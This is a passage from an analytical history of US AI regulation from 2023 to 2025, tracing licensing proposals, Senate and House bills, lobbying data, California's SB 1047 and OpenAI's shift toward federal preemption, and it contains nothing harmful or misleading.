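The two senators published their licensing plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), in early September. It had five sections of one paragraph each. The full text is in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's database of AI rules.

| Section | What the senators proposed | What a bill would still have had to settle |
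|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It could audit applicants | Where the threshold lay, and when the body must refuse or withdraw a licence |
| Liability | The body and injured people could take companies to court, and Section 230 would not protect AI | How careful a company had to be to win its case |
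| National security | Export controls and sanctions would keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries | Which models and which chips |
| Transparency | Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety. Users would know when they were dealing with AI, and a public database would record serious incidents | How much a developer could keep secret |
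| Consumers and children | People would get notice of important decisions made with AI and could ask for a human review. Strict limits would apply to generative AI for children | Which decisions, and which ages |

Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. This went further than Altman, Microsoft or Anderljung and colleagues, who had all thought that existing models did not need one. The senators also included IBM's idea of strict rules for risky uses, so a small company selling facial recognition would have needed a licence, just as OpenAI would. That made the plan easier to defend to senators who cared about present harms, but it gave many more companies a reason to oppose it.

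To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The senators did not say what would happen if a company tested its model properly and found it dangerous. They used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, as Altman had in his written testimony. To guard against capture, they wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff and perhaps a share in enforcement for state attorneys general, an office both senators had held. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *Oversight of AI* that the right to sue could bring the industry a spate of lawsuits.

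Blumenthal and Hawley presented the plan at a hearing on 12 September. Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said. "The only question is, how soon and what?" Seven senators attended, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

Brad Smith of Microsoft supported the plan with little reservation, calling it "a strong and positive step" in written testimony published as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023). He compared the licence, which a company would need before making a frontier model available, to a driver's licence. He thought licensing was indispensable for some high-risk purposes but would not deal with everything, and that the Food and Drug Administration, for instance, should go on approving drugs and learn to assess the AI in them. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on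 Oversight of AI* (2023) reported that he also repeated Microsoft's request for licences for cloud infrastructure.

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, was less enthusiastic. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing, but told the senators that uncontrollable general intelligence was "science fiction, not reality". He argued that an AI system takes an input and produces an output, and can do no harm if nobody connects the output to anything dangerous. He therefore wanted people to stand between the model and any grievous harm. This is good advice for running a power grid, but it works as a general safeguard only if everyone follows it, and by September 2023 hobbyists had been connecting language models to the internet for months with programs such as Auto-GPT. Dally added that no country or company controlled a choke point in AI development, so rules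 would work only if many countries adopted them. Nvidia would have lost sales under the framework's export controls, though that doesn't mean he was wrong.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called transparency, reducing bias and ethical principles "half measures". He thought they were necessary but did not threaten the profits that caused the trouble, and that companies would turn audits and certifications into box-checking exercises. He wanted Congress to regulate how developers design AI systems and to ban some uses completely, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. Lawmakers who go straight to guardrails, he said, never ask whether a system should exist at all. A licensing body would have to ask that question each time it considered refusing a license, but the framework contained no standard for answering it. Mazie Hirono said she was not sure what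 avoiding half measures could mean for something as ubiquitous as AI.

The sharpest exchange was about children. Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for using Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Both men thought the minimum was 13. Hawley reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a newspaper columnist to leave his wife. Smith would not commit to raising the age. He replied that Microsoft had fixed the fault the next day, and that an eighth-grader should be able to get help with algebra. When Hawley asked why parents should trust the company, Smith answered that he was not asking for trust. He added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," and Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

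Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley did not introduce their AI framework as a bill in 2023 or in the rest of that Congress. Blumenthal had told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have "a detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cited news reports that the framework would become a bill. The AGORA database, whose editors collected the text in September 2024, still classes it as a proposal. Because the framework was never introduced, no committee could mark it up, and no senator had to vote for or against its licensing requirement.

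### Schumer's forums

Schumer had announced his own plan in June, a list of objectives called the SAFE Innovation Framework. He said "the traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI (Miller, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, 2023), so he arranged nine AI Insight Forums, which he ran with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. He opened the first on 13 September, the day after Smith testified, and told the participants that "only Congress can do the job" (DailyAI, *The first AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

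The panel's 22 members included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Bill Gates, along with labour leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. More than 60 senators came. Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account "every single person raised their hands". Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks* is a transcript of his comments to reporters afterwards, so the public has only his and the participants' accounts of what happened inside.

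Nobody seems to have disputed the show of hands, but it settled very little, because a person could raise a hand for a licensing agency, labels on faked videos or more research money. Schumer also reported a call for $32 billion to support innovation. Musk wanted a federal department of AI, while Zuckerberg stressed transparency and Pichai talked about health and energy, according to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023). The participants discussed an independent agency, but The Hill reported no clear consensus on how to regulate AI or who should do it. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the executives had "loosely endorsed" regulation.

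Schumer kept the press and public out of the forum. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, both criticised him for this that day. Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* quoted a statement from Blackburn that Congress "has always conducted its business in the sunshine". Schumer replied that he had wanted an unvarnished conversation and that some of the later sessions would be open. The day before the forum, Hawley had thanked Smith for answering questions in public and said that this was how it ought to be done. He had a point, because Altman had promised Kennedy under oath at a public hearing to supply a list of tests, which let Kennedy follow up in writing and publish the inadequate reply. At the forum, an executive could support regulation in general without saying which rule he would accept.

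In *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, Lazzaro (2023) made a different complaint, that the government was limiting who took part in the conversation. The first guest list did lean heavily towards people who ran technology companies. The forums also had no legal standing and could not amend a bill or send one to the floor. Schumer could schedule a vote, so his decision to begin with nine forums mattered more than anything an executive said at them.

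### Did this take the pressure off Congress?

Nobody at the July or September hearings argued that the companies' voluntary commitments made a law less urgent, which suggests that the commitments did not make legislators relax. Blumenthal and Schumer both used them to argue for legislation. Blumenthal said in July that the promises were "only a start" and that they proved his goals were achievable without stifling innovation. Schumer told reporters after the forum that some companies would refuse to join the voluntary guidelines and would drag the others down to the "lowest common denominator", so only government could put guardrails in place.

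The senators who attend AI hearings are not typical, and a senator who had lost interest would have had no reason to come and say so. The hearings also took place before the executive order, so they are not evidence of its effect. When Biden signed the order, he said Congress still needed to act, but he asked for a data privacy law, not a licensing agency.

Kennedy gave a different reason for going slowly. He told the September hearing that most senators knew only that AI might make life much better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first". He thought they were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose, and he expected small steps. His own small step was a bill with the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz to let consumers know when they were dealing with a robot and who owned it. Klobuchar and Hawley introduced another narrow bill that day, to ban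 deceptive AI-generated content about election candidates. If Kennedy was right about his colleagues, the forums were a sensible remedy. Schumer said that most of the Senate had left the first one knowing a lot more.

The forums are easier to fault than the White House because they used up time. Klobuchar had warned in July that if senators did not act soon, "we could decay into not just partisanship but inaction." Schumer's forums ran until 6 December, and the eighth, held that day, was the one on catastrophic risk. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported in September that immediate action remained unlikely and that a budget deadlock was already preoccupying Congress. In October eight Republicans joined the Democrats in voting to remove the Speaker of the House, and the chamber spent three weeks without one. Biden signed his executive order five days after the House elected a replacement.

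Hawley blamed the leaders of both parties. In July he said that senators talked a great deal about the big technology companies but made "absolutely zero movement" towards putting meaningful legislation on the floor. He meant mainly social media, where this had gone on for years without any White House commitments or forums to explain it. Blumenthal did not accept that Schumer was in his way. In September he thanked Schumer for his support and called their efforts complementary.

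Schumer's and Biden's actions did not prevent Hawley and Blumenthal from introducing their framework as a bill, since any senator can introduce one on any day the Senate sits. They would first have had to set the threshold for requiring a license and the grounds for refusing one. Their one finished bill was on Section 230. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

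## The bills of 2024 that never reached a vote

At the start of 2024 the 118th Congress had a year left, and Blumenthal and Hawley had not turned their licensing framework into a bill. Any bill Congress had not passed by 3 January 2025 would lapse, and an election would take up much of the autumn. Schumer had spent the previous autumn holding his Insight Forums and had not yet recommended anything.

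### The Senate roadmap

Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2024, nearly a year after Altman's testimony. The 31-page report consists mostly of requests for Senate committees to consider, explore or support various measures. The largest request is for at least $32 billion a year in government spending on AI research and development outside defence, a figure that a national commission on AI and security had proposed in 2021, as FedScoop reported. The senators also supported a federal privacy law, funding for the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, and legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

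The senators gave extreme risk only a few lines in the roadmap. Witnesses at the eighth forum had submitted statements under the title "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", which the senators shortened to "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". They encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards, which companies would in practice have a large part in writing. They asked committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation". They also asked committees to define artificial general intelligence, estimate how likely it was and how much harm it could do, and then develop a policy.

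In their roadmap, the senators did not mention licensing developers, even as an idea they had rejected. Altman, Musk and Brad Smith had all attended the first forum and had publicly called for some kind of regulator. The closest the roadmap came to Altman's proposal was a request that a committee decide when pre-deployment evaluation might be needed, but it gave nobody the power to act on a bad result.

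The IAPP, a trade association whose members work on privacy and AI governance, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the roadmap, and The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* called it light on specific regulations. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. Schumer's group had partly answered this criticism in the introduction, writing that AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, so they had set out to complement the committees' work and identify areas of consensus. Schumer said in an interview that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and the group had not wanted to rush.

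Their defence is partly reasonable, since committees write most laws, and in 2023 nobody had been able to supply the definitions the senators were asking for. But Schumer had justified the forums in June 2023 by saying that traditional committee hearings were not enough for AI. Eleven months later he handed the subject back to the committees, with an election six months away. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), thought comprehensive legislation remained unlikely in that Congress.

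### The Romney group's licence

Four senators had already sent Schumer's group a much more definite proposal. On 16 April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, proposed a permanent federal framework for what they called extreme risks. Their letter, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), covered only the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. The senators admitted that a dedicated person could already find much of the information needed online, but argued that the danger was in putting it all in one tool that could answer a non-expert's questions.

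The proposal took its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's executive order. A model above it would be covered if it was general-purpose or intended for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and verify their customers' identities, much as Microsoft had suggested. Developers would have to notify the government before training a covered model, protect it from theft, and obtain a licence before releasing it. Low-risk models could be licensed for open publication, and riskier ones for vetted customers or limited public use.

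The senators left open who would issue the licences. They listed four candidates:

- an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies
- the Commerce Department
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience of nuclear secrets
- a new agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the framework as one of the first in Congress to deal with extreme risks. But its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that the senators had covered only misuse. A system that its makers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even if the people using it mean well. The executives who signed the extinction statement had not said which of these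 dangers they meant, and the Romney group chose the one that was easier to test for.

The four turned the framework into a bill and introduced it on 19 December with a fifth sponsor, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It dropped the word "licence" and the requirement to have one.

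| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer notifies the oversight body | No notice, but the developer follows federal standards for security and for reducing risk during training |
| Before release | The developer undergoes an evaluation and obtains a licence | The developer runs an evaluation that the Office designed and sends in the results |
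| What officials can do | Grant a licence, perhaps with limits on who may use the model | Start a review, finish it within 90 days, and prohibit release if the risks are "insufficiently mitigated" |
| If officials do nothing | The developer has no licence and cannot release the model | The developer can release the model |
| Penalties | None specified | Up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model, and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules |

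The penalties were severe, but the developer no longer had to wait for approval. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, described the evaluation as a "take-home test" and promised a "presumption of approval". The bill did not expressly stop a developer from releasing a model during a review, although the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. A similar system for medicines would let a company send the agency its trial results and begin selling the drug unless the agency objected.

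Even so, the drafters had made progress on the missing pass mark. The Office would first measure how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model, then test for an increase over that baseline, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended. Officials would have a year to write standard rubrics for judging whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. Congress would thus have left the hardest decision to the Office and authorised $50 million for the whole operation.

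The bill would also have prohibited the Office from requiring tests for any other risk. The Office could not have required a test of whether a model could copy itself, like the one run on GPT-4, unless self-copying counted as a cyber threat. The bill would not have required a review of a model that a company used only internally, because "deploy" meant giving access to someone outside the company.

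The sponsors' statements suggest one explanation for the softer version. Moran said they had written the bill "after receiving feedback from across the tech industry, government and other stakeholders". The politics had also changed, as Republicans had won the presidency and the Senate in November and Trump had campaigned on cancelling Biden's executive order. The sponsors did not say which mattered more.

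Romney's bill stopped because the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee 15 days before the Congress ended, too late for a hearing, and because Romney was retiring. AGORA now lists it as defunct. Romney said he hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion" for Congress and the incoming administration, so he evidently did not expect it to pass. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, published 19 months after Altman's hearing, called it the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier systems.

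### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

The accountability bill that got furthest was older and had a different purpose, which was to regulate uses of AI, much as IBM had recommended to the Senate. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) that November with three more senators from each party. It would have required websites and apps to tell users when they were seeing something the site or app had produced with generative AI. The bill's other requirements depended on what an AI system did.

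The bill would have required an organisation that used AI for decisions about housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance to send the Commerce Secretary a risk report before it started and every year afterwards. One that used AI in areas such as critical infrastructure or criminal justice would have had to assess the risks and self-certify to the Secretary that its system met federal testing standards. Developers such as OpenAI would mostly have had to give these customers information, including an overview of their training data and the known limits of their models. A bank that used GPT-4 to judge loan applications would therefore have had to report, while OpenAI could have released GPT-5 to the public without submitting any safety test.

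The sponsors also ruled out anything like a licence. Under the bill, the Secretary "may not prohibit" an organisation from releasing a system on the basis of its risk assessment. An organisation would have had to complete the assessment at least 30 days before release but would then have had 90 days to submit a report, so the Secretary might not have received it until two months after the system was in use. Thune wanted "basic rules of the road" that would "limit government intervention", according to his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

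The committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024, but a bill goes onto the Senate's calendar only when the committee formally reports it. The chair, Maria Cantwell, did that on 18 December, 140 days later, according to *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023* on the tracking site Bill Sponsor. By then Congress had two days to pass a spending bill and keep the government open. The bill's published history contains no floor vote and no explanation for the lack of one. Lack of time is enough to explain why there was no vote in December, but not why there was none that autumn, when the committee had already approved the bill and it had sponsors from both parties.

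In *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the Senate Commerce Committee announced that it had approved another bill, sponsored by Cantwell and Todd Young, that would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The bill would have created an office for research and standards without regulating anyone, but it went no further either. In January 2025 Thune became majority leader, which gave him control of the Senate's schedule. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 he was still working with Klobuchar on a successor to their bill.

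### The House Task Force

The House had no equivalent of the forums until February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a task force with twelve members from each party. Its chairs were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement. The task force published its report of more than 250 pages, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, on 17 December, two days before Romney introduced his bill.

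The task force advised Congress to ask first whether a problem was new or whether AI had only changed an old one. It favoured leaving regulation to the agencies that already oversaw each sector and giving them the expertise to do it. It also wanted Congress to legislate in steps, because the technology was changing too quickly for one law to be enough. It did not propose a licensing body, and it found limited evidence at the time for restricting models whose weights anyone can download. The Romney framework, by contrast, would not have allowed higher-risk models to be published openly.

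A sectoral approach leaves out the risk that concerned the Romney group. The Food and Drug Administration can examine an AI tool for reading X-rays, but no existing agency is responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model gives too much help to someone making a pathogen. Lieu's position suggests that a legislator could worry about extinction without supporting a new regulator. He could consistently believe that the risk deserved priority and that Congress did not yet know what to require.

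### What the lobbying figures show

Many people suspect that the companies asked for rules in public while paying lobbyists to prevent them. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, searches the quarterly forms that federal lobbying organisations must file for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". The TechCrunch article *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) reported, using OpenSecrets data, that 648 organisations lobbied on AI in 2024. Longterm Wiki's summary of the article gives the 2023 figure as 458, which makes the increase about 41 per cent. TIME reported an earlier count of 451 for 2023, including 334 organisations that had not lobbied on AI before.

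| Organisation | Federal lobbying, 2023 | Federal lobbying, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |
| a16z | $950,000 | $1.7 million |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | $8.7 million | $10.2 million |

The Anthropic figures come from the same summary, and the others come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). OpenAI began lobbying in 2023, and its spending rose more than sixfold the next year.

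These numbers show that far more organisations lobbied Congress on AI, but not what they wanted. The forms list the issues and bills that lobbyists discussed but do not require clients to state their position. *AI Lobby Expands* notes that the count includes think tanks as well as technology companies and venture capital firms. A hospital that mentions AI once counts the same as OpenAI. Two congressional staffers told TIME that the number of lobbyists they personally met had stayed roughly the same. The data also exclude state lobbying, including the fight over California's SB 1047, a safety bill for large models that the governor vetoed that September.

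The bills may also have prompted lobbying. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told TIME that the scale of Congress's work on AI bills was driving much of the engagement. Spending also does not guarantee success. ByteDance spent six times as much as OpenAI in 2024, but that April Congress passed the law requiring it to sell TikTok or lose the American market. Much larger sums came after the bills of 2024 had lapsed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025.

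If lobbyists weakened a frontier safety bill in 2024, it was most likely the Romney proposal, which lost its licensing requirement between April and December. The best evidence for this is Moran's remark about feedback from the technology industry. The disclosure data don't show which companies gave that feedback or whether any of them asked the senators to drop the requirement.

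## Companies turn from licensing to preemption, 2024 and 2025

A company's letters and testimony show what it asked for, which lobbying forms do not record. In 2023 OpenAI asked Congress for an agency that could license its models. By 2025 it wanted preemption, meaning federal law that would override state laws, even though those state laws required much less than licensing.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

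Five weeks after Altman's first Senate hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission. They concerned the European Union's draft AI Act, which put its heaviest duties on "high risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI had sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not be classed as high risk by default. Microsoft and Google had made much the same case, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on the company that put a model to a risky use, not the one that built it.

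OpenAI also asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or pictures could pass for human work. It wanted lighter treatment for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and it wanted to be able to update its models for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess them. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out that amendment and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this separate category.

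Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that European officials had asked for its views, and that both the law and the technology had changed since. The company could have changed its mind about regulation, since its staff wrote the paper two months before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman testified. Altman also told the Senate that existing models did not need a licence, which is consistent with wanting GPT-3 left alone. But in its request about updates, OpenAI had objected to waiting for officials. That is harder to reconcile with licensing, because a licensing agency would have to decide when an updated model needed a fresh assessment.

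### California's SB 1047

The first serious test of the company's position in its own country was a California bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

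The developer would have judged the risk itself, without needing a permit, and the attorney general could have sought penalties if the model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. An earlier draft would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' safety certifications, but Wiener dropped the office in August. The bill was therefore milder than the scheme Altman had outlined to Congress.

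On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener opposing his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate the gravest risks of frontier models because they concerned national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. He said he would have preferred Congress to act but did not expect it to. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed it when an actual bill was under consideration.

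Kwon's argument was respectable, because a developer cannot easily build one model for California and another for Texas. It would have been more convincing if OpenAI had been pressing for a federal law with similar duties. The company had endorsed three Senate bills that July, but none would have put a safety duty on it. One would have written the government's AI Safety Institute into law, and the other two concerned education and research computing. The endorsements did not include the federal licence the Romney group had proposed in April, which covered exactly the national security risks Kwon had in mind. Critics of the extinction statement had suspected that the companies would favour regulation in general and resist particular bills, and OpenAI's conduct in 2024 fits that suspicion well.

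In July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support SB 1047 if they amended it. It wanted the state to hold a developer responsible if a careless safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, rather than enforce safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had also retreated from licensing, since Amodei had told senators a year earlier that new models should pass a battery of safety tests before release. Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's changes. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but he added that Anthropic was not certain of this and did not endorse the bill.

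Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Eight California Democrats in the US House, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto it if it reached him, partly because the science of testing for these risks was still immature.

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. IBM had made essentially the same point to the Senate in 2023. Newsom asked a group of scholars, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise on a better law.

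### OpenAI's request of March 2025

President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending Biden's federal reporting requirement for frontier developers. Three days later he ordered his advisers to write a plan for keeping American AI dominant, and the White House asked the public for proposals. In OpenAI's proposal, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, discussed regulation first, under a heading that began with the word "Preemption".

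Lehane proposed that the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, give AI companies a single point of contact with the federal government. Participation would be "purely voluntary". Officials would test models on secure federal premises, coordinate technical standards, and share classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In return for taking part, companies would get an easier path to government contracts, protection for the information they shared, and liability protections, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. He cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although Newsom had vetoed it more than five months earlier.

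Altman's 2023 scheme would have licensed developers that passed tests. Lehane proposed instead to give developers relief from state law if they took part, and nothing in his description would have let an official stop a model that did badly. A company that stayed out would presumably have remained subject to state law, which gave it some reason to join, but the federal government would have had no power over it.

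He gave two reasons. By his count, state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and companies would have to deal with a patchwork of rules. He also argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would slow only the American companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, R1, that winter, which convinced him that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. Enforcement is hard for a model like R1, whose weights anyone can download, but a state can still regulate companies that sell a Chinese model to its residents, just as it can regulate OpenAI.

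OpenAI conceded in a footnote that displacing state laws "will require an act of Congress". So it still needed Congress to legislate, though for a different purpose than Altman had in 2023.

### Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025

Altman returned to the Senate two months later, this time before the Commerce Committee under its Republican chair, Ted Cruz. He appeared with Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the data-centre operator CoreWeave. The hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows how far the subject had shifted since Blumenthal played his cloned voice. Cruz opened by praising Congress's light touch towards the internet in the 1990s and blaming heavy regulation for Europe's slower growth. One of the first questioners, Tim Sheehy of Montana, joked that having these witnesses in charge helped him sleep better when he worried about the Terminator.

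Cruz then asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that developers needed computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of them could cause the country to lose its lead. He was also nervous about governments setting standards too early. Cruz had cited SB 1047 as an American imitation of Europe and said it had been overwhelmingly defeated, although the legislature had passed it.

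Altman's answers that day differed from those of 2023 on more than permits.

| Subject | Altman in 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A new agency would license models above a threshold, and each would have to pass tests | A heavy-handed system of prior approval would be disastrous |
| Safety standards | The government would bring experts together to write them and an agency would enforce them | Industry should work them out first. A government body could then adopt them, but the country did not need NIST to set them |
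| Outside checks | Audits by experts independent of the company and the agency | Voluntary testing by outsiders was a critical part of OpenAI's process |
| General intelligence | It might take a long time, though more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away | OpenAI was confident of reaching it during Trump's time in office |

Brad Smith had shifted too. In September 2023 he had welcomed the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, but now he told Cruz that the country had to be "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states. Yet in his last answer of the hearing, he said the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews". Such reviews could amount to a licensing requirement or be an informal consultation, and nobody asked him which he meant.

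The Democrats did not defend licensing either. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said he did not think anybody on his side of the room was proposing European-style preapproval, though most people understood that some guardrails were necessary. Two years earlier, senators from both parties had endorsed a licensing agency in Altman's presence. When Altman called prior approval disastrous in 2025, no senator reminded him that he had once proposed it.

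### Do the two testimonies contradict each other?

In Altman's defence, Cruz's question included the words "heavy handed" and a comparison to Europe, and few witnesses would have volunteered to defend a policy described that way. Altman had always wanted to spare small companies and existing models, and a person can consistently oppose official approval for ordinary products and favour it for a few extremely powerful ones. He also told Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient, and he agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk.

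But the licensing scheme Altman outlined in 2023 was not a light one, since it required prior approval, tests and audits. He had several opportunities in 2025 to say that the most powerful models were a special case, but did not. When Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming asked about a patchwork of state laws, he said that complying with 50 sets of rules would be quite bad and that he wanted one federal framework with a light touch. His 2023 proposal was also stricter on prior approval than the EU's AI Act, which Cruz had held up as a warning. The Act requires documentation for general-purpose models and, for the most capable ones, notice to the European Commission and a risk assessment, but companies do not need a permit before releasing them.

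His forecast makes the change harder to explain. In 2023 he had argued for licensing because artificial general intelligence was approaching, and in May 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching it before Trump left office in January 2029. By his earlier reasoning, licensing had become more urgent.

Altman's one explanation to Schatz was that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that policy could go too far and have really bad consequences. That is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, and plenty of people grow warier of regulators after dealing with them. His only concrete example was delay. He told Eric Schmitt of Missouri that OpenAI staff joked that each new product was "not available in the EU" because of the long process a model had to go through there. A delay of some months is a real drawback, but anyone who asks for tests before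 release has already accepted some delay.

Lehane had given a different account in March. He told Axios that there had been "a definite pivot" around the world, and that the biggest risk might now be missing the opportunity. He said companies like OpenAI had become comfortable with how they released their products, and that state legislators wrongly treated AI like social media when it was more like electricity. But OpenAI had also been comfortable with its products in 2023, when it wanted licences for later, stronger ones, so comfort with ChatGPT does not explain why it dropped the idea of licensing. The electricity comparison does not support his case well either, because American power companies are among the most closely regulated businesses in the country, and those that run reactors need the licence that Lindsey Graham had suggested as a model.

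Politics explains the timing better. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that Altman was speaking in the same building with another party in power. The researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, said the discussion had switched from restraining AI to building it out. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going". By then OpenAI also wanted a lot from Washington, including quick permits for data centres and power plants, favourable export rules, and freedom to train on copyrighted text. In January, Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres. This does not prove that Altman hid a belief in licensing to please the White House, since he may have changed his mind and found the new position convenient.

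Altman's written answers after the hearing were similarly cautious. Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. Altman replied that the company continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent development, but did not say whether it still maintained the commitments. He was more direct about a later set of promises, made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, writing that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" them. He may just have been tactful about the Biden commitments because President Trump disliked Biden's AI policy.

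### Where Anthropic differed

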